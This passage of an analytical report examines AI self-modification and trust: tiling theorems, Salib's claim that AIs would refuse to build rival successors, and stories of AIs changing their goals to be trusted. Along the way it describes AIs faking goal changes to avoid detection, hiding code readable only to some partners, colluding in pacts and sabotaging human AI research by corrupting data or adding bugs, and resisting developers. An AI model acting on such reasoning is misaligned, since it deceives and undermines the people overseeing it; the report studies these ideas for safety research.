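2. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is exactly as good overall as its actual policy.
3. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying action.
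4. That response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the first step.

The paper also criticizes this theorem, because Policy Coordination comes close to assuming what the theorem is supposed to show. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and its decision procedure plays almost no part in the argument.

A third theorem covers an agent that reasons about that procedure. Each self-modification may now set the agent's response to only one observation, which cannot be the current one, and may not trigger further modifications. Suppose the agent is considering such a modification.

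1. Fixing the later response is worth the same as pretending to do so, given that the agent will respond that way anyway. The paper calls this assumption Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions, made up of an ordinary action now and any available action later.
3. The agent may not know which later action belongs to the best pair. But if it learned only that it would take that action, whichever it is, it would expect at least the value of the best pair. This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
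4. The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair. This is Action Coordination, and it rules out the button game.
5. The agent is certain that it will take the action that looks best by itself, because UDT 1.0 always does. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

So the agent expects to do at least as well by taking its best ordinary action now and leaving the later choice open. The agent doesn't need to know what it will choose, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean Principle.

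The result depends on Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. An agent that expected an error in its later calculation might expect less value from the later choice, and would then prefer to fix the choice now. The proof also requires the agent to estimate its own future estimates, and the known methods for doing this consistently require more computation than any real agent has. Demski and colleagues think the limit of one changed response could be relaxed considerably, but not removed for agents that learn from experience, because such an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time.

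Another difficulty is that UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, which are terrible if the agent has barely begun to think. The paper looks for a solution in a variant of the predictor's coin toss. On heads, the predictor asks for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin is biased by an unknown amount, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay, because the coin is fair on average.

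An updateless agent therefore uses evidence unless something else depends on its ignoring that evidence. Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, so that bad early beliefs do less damage, but they have no proof that it can. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when the agent has only thought for longer.

### Partners that respond to more than behaviour

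The paper does not apply Policy Fairness to partners that read code, so the argument here is this report's own. One of the paper's examples of unfairness is punishing an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python. Two CliqueBots written in those languages punish each other for this difference. If a CliqueBot gains a comment but still checks for the old text, it behaves exactly as before, yet the original version now exploits it. Policy Fairness and Fine-Grained Fairness both fail, so none of the paper's theorems apply to the agent.

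The agent may still not want to change. A partner that accepts only the old text gives it an extra reason to keep that text, so the theorem's conclusion can still hold even though its proof fails. The conclusion can fail when partners accept only some other text. Suppose most of a population of CliqueBots has installed an upgrade. An agent with the old code gets at most 1 from each upgraded partner, but would get 2 if it installed the upgrade too. Imitating an upgraded agent's moves wouldn't help. The agent therefore strictly prefers to modify itself, although there may be nothing wrong with how it makes decisions.

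The theorems cover FairBot as a partner for some modifications but not others. FairBot keeps cooperating after a rewrite that provably preserves the agent's moves, but not after a switch to an opaque network. Trust is always relative to a set of modifications, so we can limit the set to rewrites that the partner can verify, and the theorem for UDT 1.1 then applies. Partners that run the agent's code respond only to the resulting move, so they need no such limit if they have enough computing power to run both versions.

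A partner that judges similarity is fair if its measure depends only on behaviour, including exam answers, and unfair if it compares code or internal structure. An agent that learns more may then score as less similar, but the partner is still fair in the paper's sense because the agent could have given its old answers. Policy Fairness is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds, but also less reassuring, since a fair partner can still penalise improvement.

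The assumption also concerns what the agent expects, which may be wrong. An agent that mistakenly thought its partners responded only to its behaviour would satisfy Policy Fairness. It would see no harm in adding a comment to its source code, and would then lose the cooperation of every CliqueBot it played with.

Even with fair partners, the theorems are of little use for upgrades that add ability. They compare a self-modifying policy with an imitation of it, which assumes the agent can carry out the imitation. This is plausible if the upgrade is a new rule the agent already understands. A faster processor is more like the hamster dance, where the agent can't copy moves it can't work out. So an agent could still want the processor even if it satisfied Policy Fairness in every game it played.

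### Later work on weaker assumptions

Demski followed the paper with *Communication & Trust* in September 2025. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, the earlier paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects the agent knows with certainty, while in the later one the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. It brings the theory closer to ordinary upgrades, which can go wrong, and to accidents, which can change an agent that never meant to modify itself.

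*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption that the agent knows how good a later choice will be, letting its expectation fall short by some amount *ε*. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the error doesn't accumulate, and the agent prefers a self-modification by at most *ε*. For an agent that makes decisions repeatedly and learns from the results, the paper shows that, under further conditions, the average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero. The agent may still sometimes prefer to modify itself, but such preferences must become rarer or weaker.

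One of those conditions is that the agent's action in one situation gives no information about its action in another. This condition is unnecessary if the agent commits to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, at a rate that gradually falls to zero. Such exploration was a problem for the 2018 attempt at probabilistic tiling, because its proof assumed that the agent always takes the action it considers best.

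The agent can explore without making any irreversible modification. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, a modification is worth the same as an ordinary pair of actions, so the agent can try the pair to learn what the modification would be worth. This shortcut would mislead the agent if its partner checked code. The agent would try out its upgraded behaviour while still running its old code, its partner would cooperate, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the upgrade was safe.

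In 2026, Demski's research still focused on how an agent can trust itself, as an easier question to settle before asking when people can justifiably trust AI. Demski writes on MATS's *Abram Demski* page that there are "still fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. The proofs in *Tiling Without Omniscience* assume that the agent and its successor share one set of probability estimates. They leave open the case where the successor does its own learning and forms its own estimates, which matters for almost any real upgrade. The original would then need some way to judge decisions based on those estimates. The paper suggests that the original might tell its successor which comparisons the successor's estimates have to get right, without trying to predict what the successor will do.

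## An AI that declines to improve itself because the result might be a rival

An agent that can't judge a successor's decisions has the simpler option of not creating one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would choose not to. Lawfare published a version of the paper in May 2024. In this argument, the original AI is like a partner that refuses to deal with an improved agent, except that it can also prevent that agent from existing.

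Most accounts of danger from AI assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal, and that the improved version would do it again. Salib accepts the usual reasons for fearing the result. A highly capable AI could have any goal, and whatever its goal, it would probably find it useful to protect itself and gather resources. Nobody knows how to align such a system, meaning to make sure that it pursues the goals its maker wants. But these reasons apply just as well when the maker is an AI thinking of building a better AI. The argument only requires AIs to act as if they felt fear, not to actually feel it.

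### How a successor becomes a rival

Salib calls the original system AI1 and the improved one AI2, and supposes that AI1 makes paper clips. In the simplest case, the two have separate goals. AI1 builds the more powerful AI2 to collect the world's steel, and AI2 starts dismantling the hardware AI1 runs on. AI1 tries to disable AI2, but AI2 can't collect steel if it is switched off, so it destroys AI1.

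AI1 might instead give AI2 a copy of its own goal. Humans can't easily write down what they want, but AI1 may be able to copy its objective function, the formula programmers wrote to score its behaviour during training. Copying doesn't help if the function gives each system credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, because AI2 would then compete with AI1 for the same metal.

To avoid this, AI1 could have both systems serve a single objective function, stored in one place, so that they always had the same score. It could run AI2 alongside itself, or retrain its own code until it became AI2. Salib thinks even this would fail, because AI1 may not care about its objective function.

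A system trained with rewards may come to value something that merely accompanied the reward. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which used up one key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all, although half were useless. AI1 may likewise have learned to value bending metal, because that was how it made paper clips. If AI2 discovers that casting is more efficient, it may come to value casting. It would make more paper clips than AI1, but AI1 would regard the metal as wasted.

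Salib expects this to happen by default. During training, many goals earn the same reward as the intended one, so a system is likely to hit on one of the others first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People, for example, choose what to have for breakfast without thinking about how many descendants they will have. And developers discard systems that pursue the reward too directly, such as by tampering with the score.

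AI1 can't simply copy its learned goals into AI2, because they are spread across billions of parameters. It would first have to work out what those parameters mean, which is also one of the main obstacles for humans trying to align AI.

AI1 could copy itself without new training, which would leave its goals unchanged. But those goals probably refer to itself, because training rewarded it for its own output and not for everyone's. A copy that wants to maximise its own bending would therefore compete with AI1. Large groups of agents can also behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. Faster hardware seems safer still, but Salib points out that a human mind running at enormous speed would probably solve problems differently and struggle to deal with a world that moved so slowly.

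The argument is much the same whether AI1 builds AI2 or turns into it. Salib notes that what matters is whether AI1's goals survive, and that puzzles about metaphysical identity can be left aside. AI1 might gladly let a system with exactly its own priorities replace it, but it would have no reason to welcome one that kept its name and memories while preferring casting.

### An economic model of the same refusal

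The economist Joshua Gans had already found a similar incentive in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The paper models a "jungle" economy where any agent can take everything from a weaker one. Humans differ in strength, and a paper-clip AI starts with none. It can use resources to become stronger, and strength lets it seize more resources. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it is stronger than every human and owns everything.

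Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. This specialist would be stronger than the AI that switched it on and would take all the resources for itself. If the paper-clip AI switched it on, it would end up making no paper clips, so it does better to leave the specialist off and make some. It will still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they can't take anything from it. The research AIs won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason the paper-clip AI doesn't.

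Gans doubts that the paper-clip AI could solve the problem by giving the specialist a safer goal, such as seizing resources and handing them over. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished, so it would keep itself running and continue gathering power in case it needed more.

The model depends on the improved AI being a separate agent. If an AI could become more powerful while binding itself to its original goals, it would still seize everything. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this. Salib considers the model's assumptions highly debatable, including that the AI can't solve alignment. In his own argument, he treats alignment as something an AI might learn to do, and considers what else it will have learned by then.

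### Which ability comes first

An AI's decision about whether to improve itself depends on three abilities: making the improvement, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning its successor. Salib considers the six orders in which these abilities could appear.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Apparent danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
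| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because he expects AI to acquire easier abilities before harder ones. To see the risk, a system has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it has to know this and be very good at machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still. There seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable AI with the right goals, so a search for one with the right goals would turn up many capable AIs without them along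 the way.

Humans fit this ranking, since most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib saw the same pattern in GPT-4, which could explain why one AI might threaten another but was not yet very good at machine-learning research.

Salib also argues that the orders of development that look dangerous are likely only in worlds that are safer for other reasons. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. If alignment came before any understanding of the risk, AIs would have to become aligned without trying, perhaps by discovering moral truths that any intelligent system would accept. It is less reassuring if the ability to improve AI comes first. A narrow system might be very good at improving AI without understanding its own goals, just as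 a chess engine is good at chess. In the shorter version he posted on the Alignment Forum, Salib calls this extremely dangerous but doesn't count it as self-improvement, because humans would be directing it.

The third order leads Salib to predict that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". AIs would refuse to improve themselves further until they could align their successors, which would give humans a chance to solve the alignment problem first.

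Readers of the Alignment Forum version doubted that an AI would have to wait. One suggested that it start with improvements that seem very safe, such as faster processors or a built-in calculator, and use the added intelligence to prove that deeper changes were safe. Another proposed that it make copies of itself that would work on alignment and then delete themselves. Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, but thought they were also less likely to transform an AI's abilities.

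A third reader proposed small changes with regular backups. Salib replied that a successor with new goals would want to protect them and so would not want to go back. This is a good reply if the successor controls the backups, but AI1 could instead leave an unchanged copy of itself in charge, with the power to reverse each change. That would work only while the improved version was too weak to stop the copy, so AI1 might be able to make several modest changes but not a large one.

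### Agreeing not to improve

AIs that would each prefer to stay as they are might still improve themselves out of fear that others will. Human developers seem to be in this position, since each expects its competitors to continue. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate more easily because there would be only a few at first, they might be able to show each other their code, and an AI could infer another's plans if the two were exact copies.

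How much help AIs need to refrain from improving themselves depends on the game they are in. Salib suggests it may be a stag hunt, in which each AI does best to refrain if the others do. Suppose two AIs get 3 each if neither improves and 1 each if both do. If only one improves, it gets 2, because it now faces a dangerous successor, and the other gets 0. An AI that expects the other to refrain with probability *p* gets 3*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from improving. It should refrain if *p* is above 1/2, so moderate confidence is enough. But if improving alone were worth 4, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each AI's restraint would have to depend on the other's, as it does between two FairBots or two exact copies.

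Showing code may not provide this. Salib acknowledges that the other AI has to understand the relevant parts, which may be difficult. This is awkward for his argument, since AI1 feared AI2 partly because it couldn't read a trained network's goals. An AI that could read a rival's network well enough to rely on its restraint might also be able to check its own successor, and it would then have less reason to avoid improving itself. Checking one promise may be easier than checking every goal, but a promise never to improve covers all of a rival's future decisions. Running the rival's code to see its next move, as the simulating program does in a single game, wouldn't show whether the rival would keep that promise.

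Exact copies don't need to inspect each other, because each can expect the others to decide as it does. This gives each copy a reason not to improve itself, but only while they all stay the same. Once a developer gives one copy extra training, that copy may be able to improve itself without the others doing so, and the others can no longer predict what it will do from their own intentions.

Self-improvement is also a change of this kind. The first copy to improve itself is still a member of the pact when it decides to do so, but it makes every later decision as a different agent. Even its decision to improve will match the other copies' decisions only if they all face the same choice with the same information. Copies working in different places will build up different records, and a chance to improve may come to only one of them.

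The copies could behave like CliqueBots and refrain from improving themselves only while all their code matched. This would catch every secret upgrade, but harmless changes would also end the pact. Suppose there are ten copies, and each month there is a 2% chance that a given copy's owner alters its code. The chance that all ten are still identical after a year is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%. A more tolerant pact would allow changes that left a member's goals and restraint intact. To enforce it, the members would have to identify those changes, but they had agreed not to improve because they couldn't do this for their own successors.

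Another problem is that humans would go on building new AIs. Salib suggests that the existing ones might sabotage this work by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. They would have an extra motive, since people tend to stop running old models once better ones exist. One reader objected that this hardly seemed stable. Any new model built despite the sabotage would have different code from the start, so it would never have belonged to a pact of exact copies.

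### Perfect and slightly imperfect agents

Mathematical work on self-modification supports part of Salib's argument. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that differ in how they evaluate a future in which they have changed. One of them, the "realistic" agent, is foresighted and preserves its goals. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it adopts later will choose actions just as good by its original standard. The proof is by induction. Switching to a worse policy would itself have a lower expected value, so an agent that has chosen optimally so far won't switch.

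The other two agents can fail badly. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have at that time. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a command for changing its utility function so that every outcome gets the highest score. If it is hedonistic, it enters the command and no longer cares about chess. A realistic agent doesn't, because its changed self would win fewer games. An "ignorant" agent assumes it will keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident.

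AI1 resembles the realistic agent, but the theorem doesn't address AI1's worry that its successor might be a rival. The realistic agent knows exactly which policy it is adopting, so it can't be mistaken about what its successor will do. It also chooses perfectly from the start, so no successor could choose better. The theorem therefore gives a standard for accepting a successor, but doesn't help an agent that can't tell whether its successor meets it.

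Real agents do make imperfect choices, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* shows how much this can matter. An agent gets between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Its choices may cost it up to ε in total, as valued at the start. If it can modify itself, the value it loses from its remaining future after *n* steps can be as high as

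ε/γⁿ,

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could have had. The paper on bounded-rational agents shows that losses really can grow at about this rate.

With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the most the agent can lose is 100. Under the formula, the loss can reach 0.27 after 100 steps, 2.0 after 300, 15 after 500 and the full 100 after 688. In the paper's example, each version of the agent hands over to the next. Every version makes the right choice for hundreds of steps, but all later versions make the wrong one. The first version can accept this plan because it gives almost no weight to losses so far in the future.

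Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect choice. An agent with slightly wrong goals or beliefs may lose some value at every step. But if it always chooses the best option by its own standards, the loss doesn't grow over time, because the agent never adopts a policy it considers worse. All of these results describe worst cases, and the same paper does not predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate so badly.

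An imperfect agent therefore has a reason not to improve itself even when its successor would never attack it, but only if it cares enough about the distant future. The agent in the example discounts the future heavily, so by its own valuation it loses at most 0.1 from the plan. Such an agent might understand the risk and still improve itself.

### Agents that improve anyway

Even if most AIs are reluctant to improve themselves, it takes only one to go ahead. Suppose 100 different AIs could improve themselves, and each has a 95% chance of declining, independently of the others. The chance that all of them decline is 0.6%. The ones that go ahead will tend to be those that don't care whether their goals survive, like the hedonistic agent, or those that misjudge the danger, like the ignorant one. They will also become more capable than the cautious ones, and so have more influence over what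 happens next. If the 100 were copies of a single model, they would probably decide alike, and the chance that all decline would be close to 95%. Salib's argument is therefore strongest when there are very few kinds of AI.

Humans can also improve an AI without asking it. Salib concedes that they might push AI beyond human level themselves and lose the time a pause would have given them. An AI that declines to design its successor can't prevent this unless it also resists its developers.

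Only some self-modifying systems let the old version decide whether to accept a change. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues use as an example, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system from 2025, uses tests instead of a proof. An agent modifies its own code, and the procedure favours versions that score well on programming tasks, without the old version's consent.

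### The predicted plateau

AI progress had sped up by late 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's general index of capabilities had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

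METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although Bot Mutiny adds that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. These estimates are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even 1.3 would be an acceleration, and according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

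Other work by METR suggests the same. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find rapid gains in publicly available models, and add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

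The absence of a pause refutes Salib's prediction if he meant that progress would slow once AI could understand the risk and do the research. The abilities have so far appeared in the order he expected. Models could explain the danger in 2023, and they were speeding up AI research by 2026, when nobody had solved alignment. A defender could reply that AI has not yet reached human level as Salib defines it, which is matching an average person at every cognitive task. But he expected a pause because an AI at that level would see the danger, and GPT-4 could already describe it.

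The acceleration does not refute his claim about what an AI would do if the choice were its own, because people decide to train each new model and assign current models to help. A model that does this work may have no lasting goal that a successor would threaten, or it may have one and help anyway. Some models may prefer not to help, but any such reluctance has been too weak to stop the acceleration. A better test would be to offer an AI with lasting goals of its own an upgrade it could refuse, and see whether it accepted when it couldn't check the upgraded version's goals.

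## An agent that modifies itself in order to be trusted

The AI in Salib's argument won't improve itself because its successor might have different goals. Another agent may change its goals deliberately because others will treat the new version better. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) tells a story about an AI that does this.

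### A promise the agent would otherwise break

The AI starts out below human level and cares only about how many paperclips exist.

1. It improves itself to roughly human level. Its programmers now fear it, but they also hope it will make them rich and famous, so they ask what it can do to reassure them.
2. It considers promising to look after them. But it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and they would probably realise this.
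3. It changes its goals instead, giving equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.
4. Other people still have reason to fear it, so it changes its goals again. Paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity now get a third of the weight each.
5. The programmers read about the "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to care about people until it is too powerful to stop. The AI responds by rewriting the code for its goals so that humans can understand it more easily.
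6. It gives itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know.
7. It becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but no longer wants to.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that usually must hold before an agent will change its goals. The agent must expect the change to serve its present goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its goals. An AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals.

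The AI may fail to earn trust if it keeps its old goals and only acts as if it had the new ones. For example, suppose Alice can be nice or mean to the AI, which promises her a reward for being nice. If she is nice, she loses 1 and the AI gains 5. If the AI then gives her the reward, it loses 2 and she gains 3. Once Alice has been nice, the AI does better to keep the reward. She foresees this and is mean, so both get 0. If the AI visibly gives itself a penalty of more than 2 for breaking its word, it will give her the reward, and Alice can rely on that. She then gets 2, and the AI gets 3 as measured by its original goals.

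Concern for its reputation might also make the AI keep its word, but the ability to change its goals weakens this motive. An AI that cheated Alice could later modify itself to regain people's trust, so it has less to lose by cheating. And once everyone knows that an AI can bind itself to be honest, they will distrust one that doesn't.

However, an agent would rather bind itself to particular promises than to honesty in general, because complete honesty can leave it worse off. Suppose the AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, and the AI loses 10. One who knows it is strong will leave it alone, and one who is unsure will raid the fields, in which case the AI loses 2. If the attacker knows that the AI may lie, he learns nothing from what it says, so he always raids. If he knows that it can't lie, it will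 announce when the castle is strong, and he will infer from its silence when the castle is weak. The honest AI therefore loses 5 on average, while the one that may lie loses only 2.

### What happens to goal preservation

Stephen Omohundro, who argued that agents preserve their goals, already allowed for this kind of exception. An agent might deter attacks by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and letting its opponents see that desire.

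According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the formal version of the argument by Everitt and colleagues assumes that the agent is foresighted, judges the future by its present goals, and has a utility function that doesn't favour modification itself. The paperclip AI meets all these conditions and still changes its goals. It violates another assumption, modification independence, because its programmers inspect its goals before deciding whether to switch it off, so what it observes next depends on those goals. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover agents whose goals their partners can inspect.

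Miller and colleagues use their conclusion to challenge the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in any environment. They argue that a more intelligent agent will better understand which goals would improve its dealings with others, so its goals will come to depend on its intelligence. They accept the weaker thesis that each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment.

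They deliberately leave decision theory aside, but it matters here. An updateless agent could reward Alice without changing its goals, because a policy of rewarding her would have looked best beforehand. It would still have to convince her that it was updateless, so she would need to see inside it either way.

### Getting smarter inside a coalition

Later in the story, the AI spreads through space and meets agents built by other civilisations. These agents form coalitions and fight over resources. When a member of a coalition becomes smarter, the others expect it to find better ways of betraying them. So each member spends much of its new resources looking for changes to its goals that will make it look trustworthy, "falsely or not".

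A simple calculation shows why the others are right to worry. Suppose an agent can either really change its goals and then use half its resources for its original purpose, or pretend to change them and use all its resources for that purpose, but get nothing if its partners catch it. By its original goals, a real change is worth 1/2 and pretending is worth *b*, the probability of not getting caught. The AI in the story considers pretending and decides that it is likely to get caught. If an upgrade raised *b* from 0.3 to 0.6, the same AI with the same goals would pretend. An agent that wants others to believe it has changed its goals should therefore change them early, while the others can still detect a fake.

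Miller and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which all the agents have the same technology and any that falls slightly behind its rivals dies. Each day they meet in random pairs to play a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma. They can reliably cooperate only by having goals that show they will cooperate with anyone whose goals show the same. Let *p* be the share of an agent's goals that it devotes to influencing others. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, every agent has to raise its own *p* to keep up with its rivals, until *p* is close to 1 and the agents have given up almost everything they wanted the resources for.

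The agents could agree on a maximum *p*, but an agent might secretly exceed it in a way only one neighbour could see. The surviving agents might all end up with nearly the same goals. But if, for example, aggressive agents do best against passive ones and worst against each other, some of each will survive.

### Making code easier to inspect

An agent that hopes to cooperate with others has a reason to write its code so that they can easily prove things about it. If it doesn't want to reveal everything, it and its partners could submit their code to a program that reports only their goals. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, suggests that systems produced by training may at first be too opaque to make credible promises, even if their other abilities are superhuman. They might later redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because this would let them make better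 deals.

An agent that simplifies itself to be trusted may lose capability, because it can't always rewrite a complicated algorithm in a simpler form that does the same work. Some interpretability researchers think the loss is small, since many models can usually fit the same data and some of them are likely to be understandable. Leskelä doubts that this applies to general intelligence, especially when agents are competing and computing time matters.

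The agent also has to know how its partner will read the code. It could ask the partner and adapt, but the next partner may use a different method. For instance, a FairBot that adopts a stronger proof system to suit one partner can lose the cooperation of a PrudentBot.

One reply is that the agent doesn't have to simplify all of its code. It could put a short, readable routine in charge of the decisions that concern its partner, like the fixed cooperation routine described earlier, and if the partner stopped cooperating, return to its usual way of deciding. But a readable routine also exposes its mistakes. Even a partner whose routine is honest might have set up a hidden program beforehand to look for flaws in the agent's. Leskelä also doubts that one part of a capable agent can be cleanly separated from the rest, which might use the trustworthy part in underhanded ways.

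Even if an agent's code is perfectly readable, others can't tell from it what the agent did before the code became readable. The agent may have left something in its surroundings that will help it cheat later, and checking for this would take a lot of work.

Agents that can't read each other could jointly build a much more powerful system to check their promises. If their abilities were similar, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The checker would have to keep growing as the agents improved, and might use more resources than they gained by cooperating. It might also need an enormous advantage in ability over the agents. Leskelä notes that people, with 86 billion neurons, still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm that has 302.

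Promises have an advantage over threats here because a partner has a reason to help check a promise that will benefit it, while the target of a threat may do better by refusing to check.

### What the later self will do

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that an agent's promise is worth something only if the other side can tell how the agent's distant future self will decide. In his example, a paperclip AI locked inside a computer offers its captors half the universe if they let it out. They study its code without fully understanding it, guess that it has a 50% chance of keeping its word, and release it because they conclude that the offer is worth a quarter of the universe.

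Soares assumed that the AI, like an updateless agent, would keep its promise if its release had depended on whether it would. But once the AI is vastly more capable, it can work out whether its captors would still have released it if it had been going to betray them. They would have, because they were guessing, so keeping the promise would mean giving up half the universe and gaining nothing.

Suppose the captors release an AI with probability *a* if it will keep its promise and with probability *b* if it will break it. An AI that will keep its promise expects *a*/2 of the universe, and one that will break it expects *b*. Keeping the promise is better only if *a* is more than twice *b*, and if the captors are merely guessing, *a* equals *b*. An honest AI can try to raise *a* by making its code clearer. But a dishonest one gains twice as much from an equal increase in *b*, so it has a stronger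 incentive to look honest.

If the captors asked for only one star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, *a* would need to be only very slightly larger than *b*. Soares thought even this would probably fail, because a superintelligent AI could study how its captors had made their decision and become almost certain that they had been looking in the wrong part of its code.

An agent could also be readable to only some partners. In Soares's example, the AI hides a password in an obscure part of its mind. It cooperates with anyone who can find it and betrays everyone else. A highly capable partner would see that it could trust the AI, while the captors would see only a few parts they didn't understand.

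If the AI really changed its goals, as in the paperclip story, its later self would keep the promise because it wanted to, without considering how it had been released. The captors would still have to tell a real change from a fake one. Soares suspected that anyone who could read an AI that well could more easily build a friendly one in the first place.

### Building a joint successor

In the discussion of his post on self-modification, Slepnev proposed that two agents build a joint successor while both watch, so that neither has to read the other's existing code. They would first bargain over the successor's design, and after building it they would gradually hand over their resources and shut down. The successor would then pursue their combined goals.

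Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs in this position with companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, while those that merge have to keep making sure that managers serve the owners. Two AIs that merged would need to check their successor only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

The procedure also removes the problem of an improved agent facing an unimproved partner. Both become the same new agent, so it doesn't matter that one has changed since the other last inspected it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a trusted service can build a machine from any program the players submit, and let it make the moves of players who hand over control. Both players submit a program that cooperates if both have handed over control and otherwise defects. A player who submits something else,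 or keeps control, gets at most 1 instead of 2. CliqueBots also cooperate because their programs match, but these players can be completely different until they agree on a program.

The less capable agent still has to understand the design. The more capable one might propose a successor with a flaw that its partner can't see, and if they allow only designs that the less capable agent can check, they may have to settle for a less capable successor. Outside partners also face new code, so a CliqueBot that cooperated with one of the originals will defect against the joint successor.

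### Bargaining over the design

Dai had suggested that the successor maximise a weighted average of the two agents' utility functions, but soon found cases where this doesn't work (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither cares about anything less. They can't both succeed. A successor that gave the goals equal weight would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. They could instead agree to toss a coin and build a successor with the winner's goal, which would give each about an even chance.

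Differences in belief cause similar trouble. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either could spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each would try its own, expecting 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either, and try neither. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

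### Objections to the procedure

Slepnev wanted to prevent cheating at the moment of shutdown by using a process in which any deviation would help the other side, but he didn't specify one. One way is to program the successor to act exactly as the first agent would have if the second fails to hand over its resources, and as the second would have if the first fails. Then neither agent loses anything by going first. The agents can also limit the damage from cheating by taking turns handing over 1% of their resources at a time, so that a cheat gains at most 1% before the other stops. This doesn't work for things that can't be divided, such as a privilege that a third party has granted to one of them.

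Watching the construction protects the agents from faked source code only if they can trust their tools. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can add instructions that don't appear in the source, so the agents would have to check the compiler and the hardware too. One critic, drawing on business experience, said that almost every deal involved some cheating, always of a new kind. Slepnev believed that superintelligent agents would find a way around this, but that prediction doesn't explain how.

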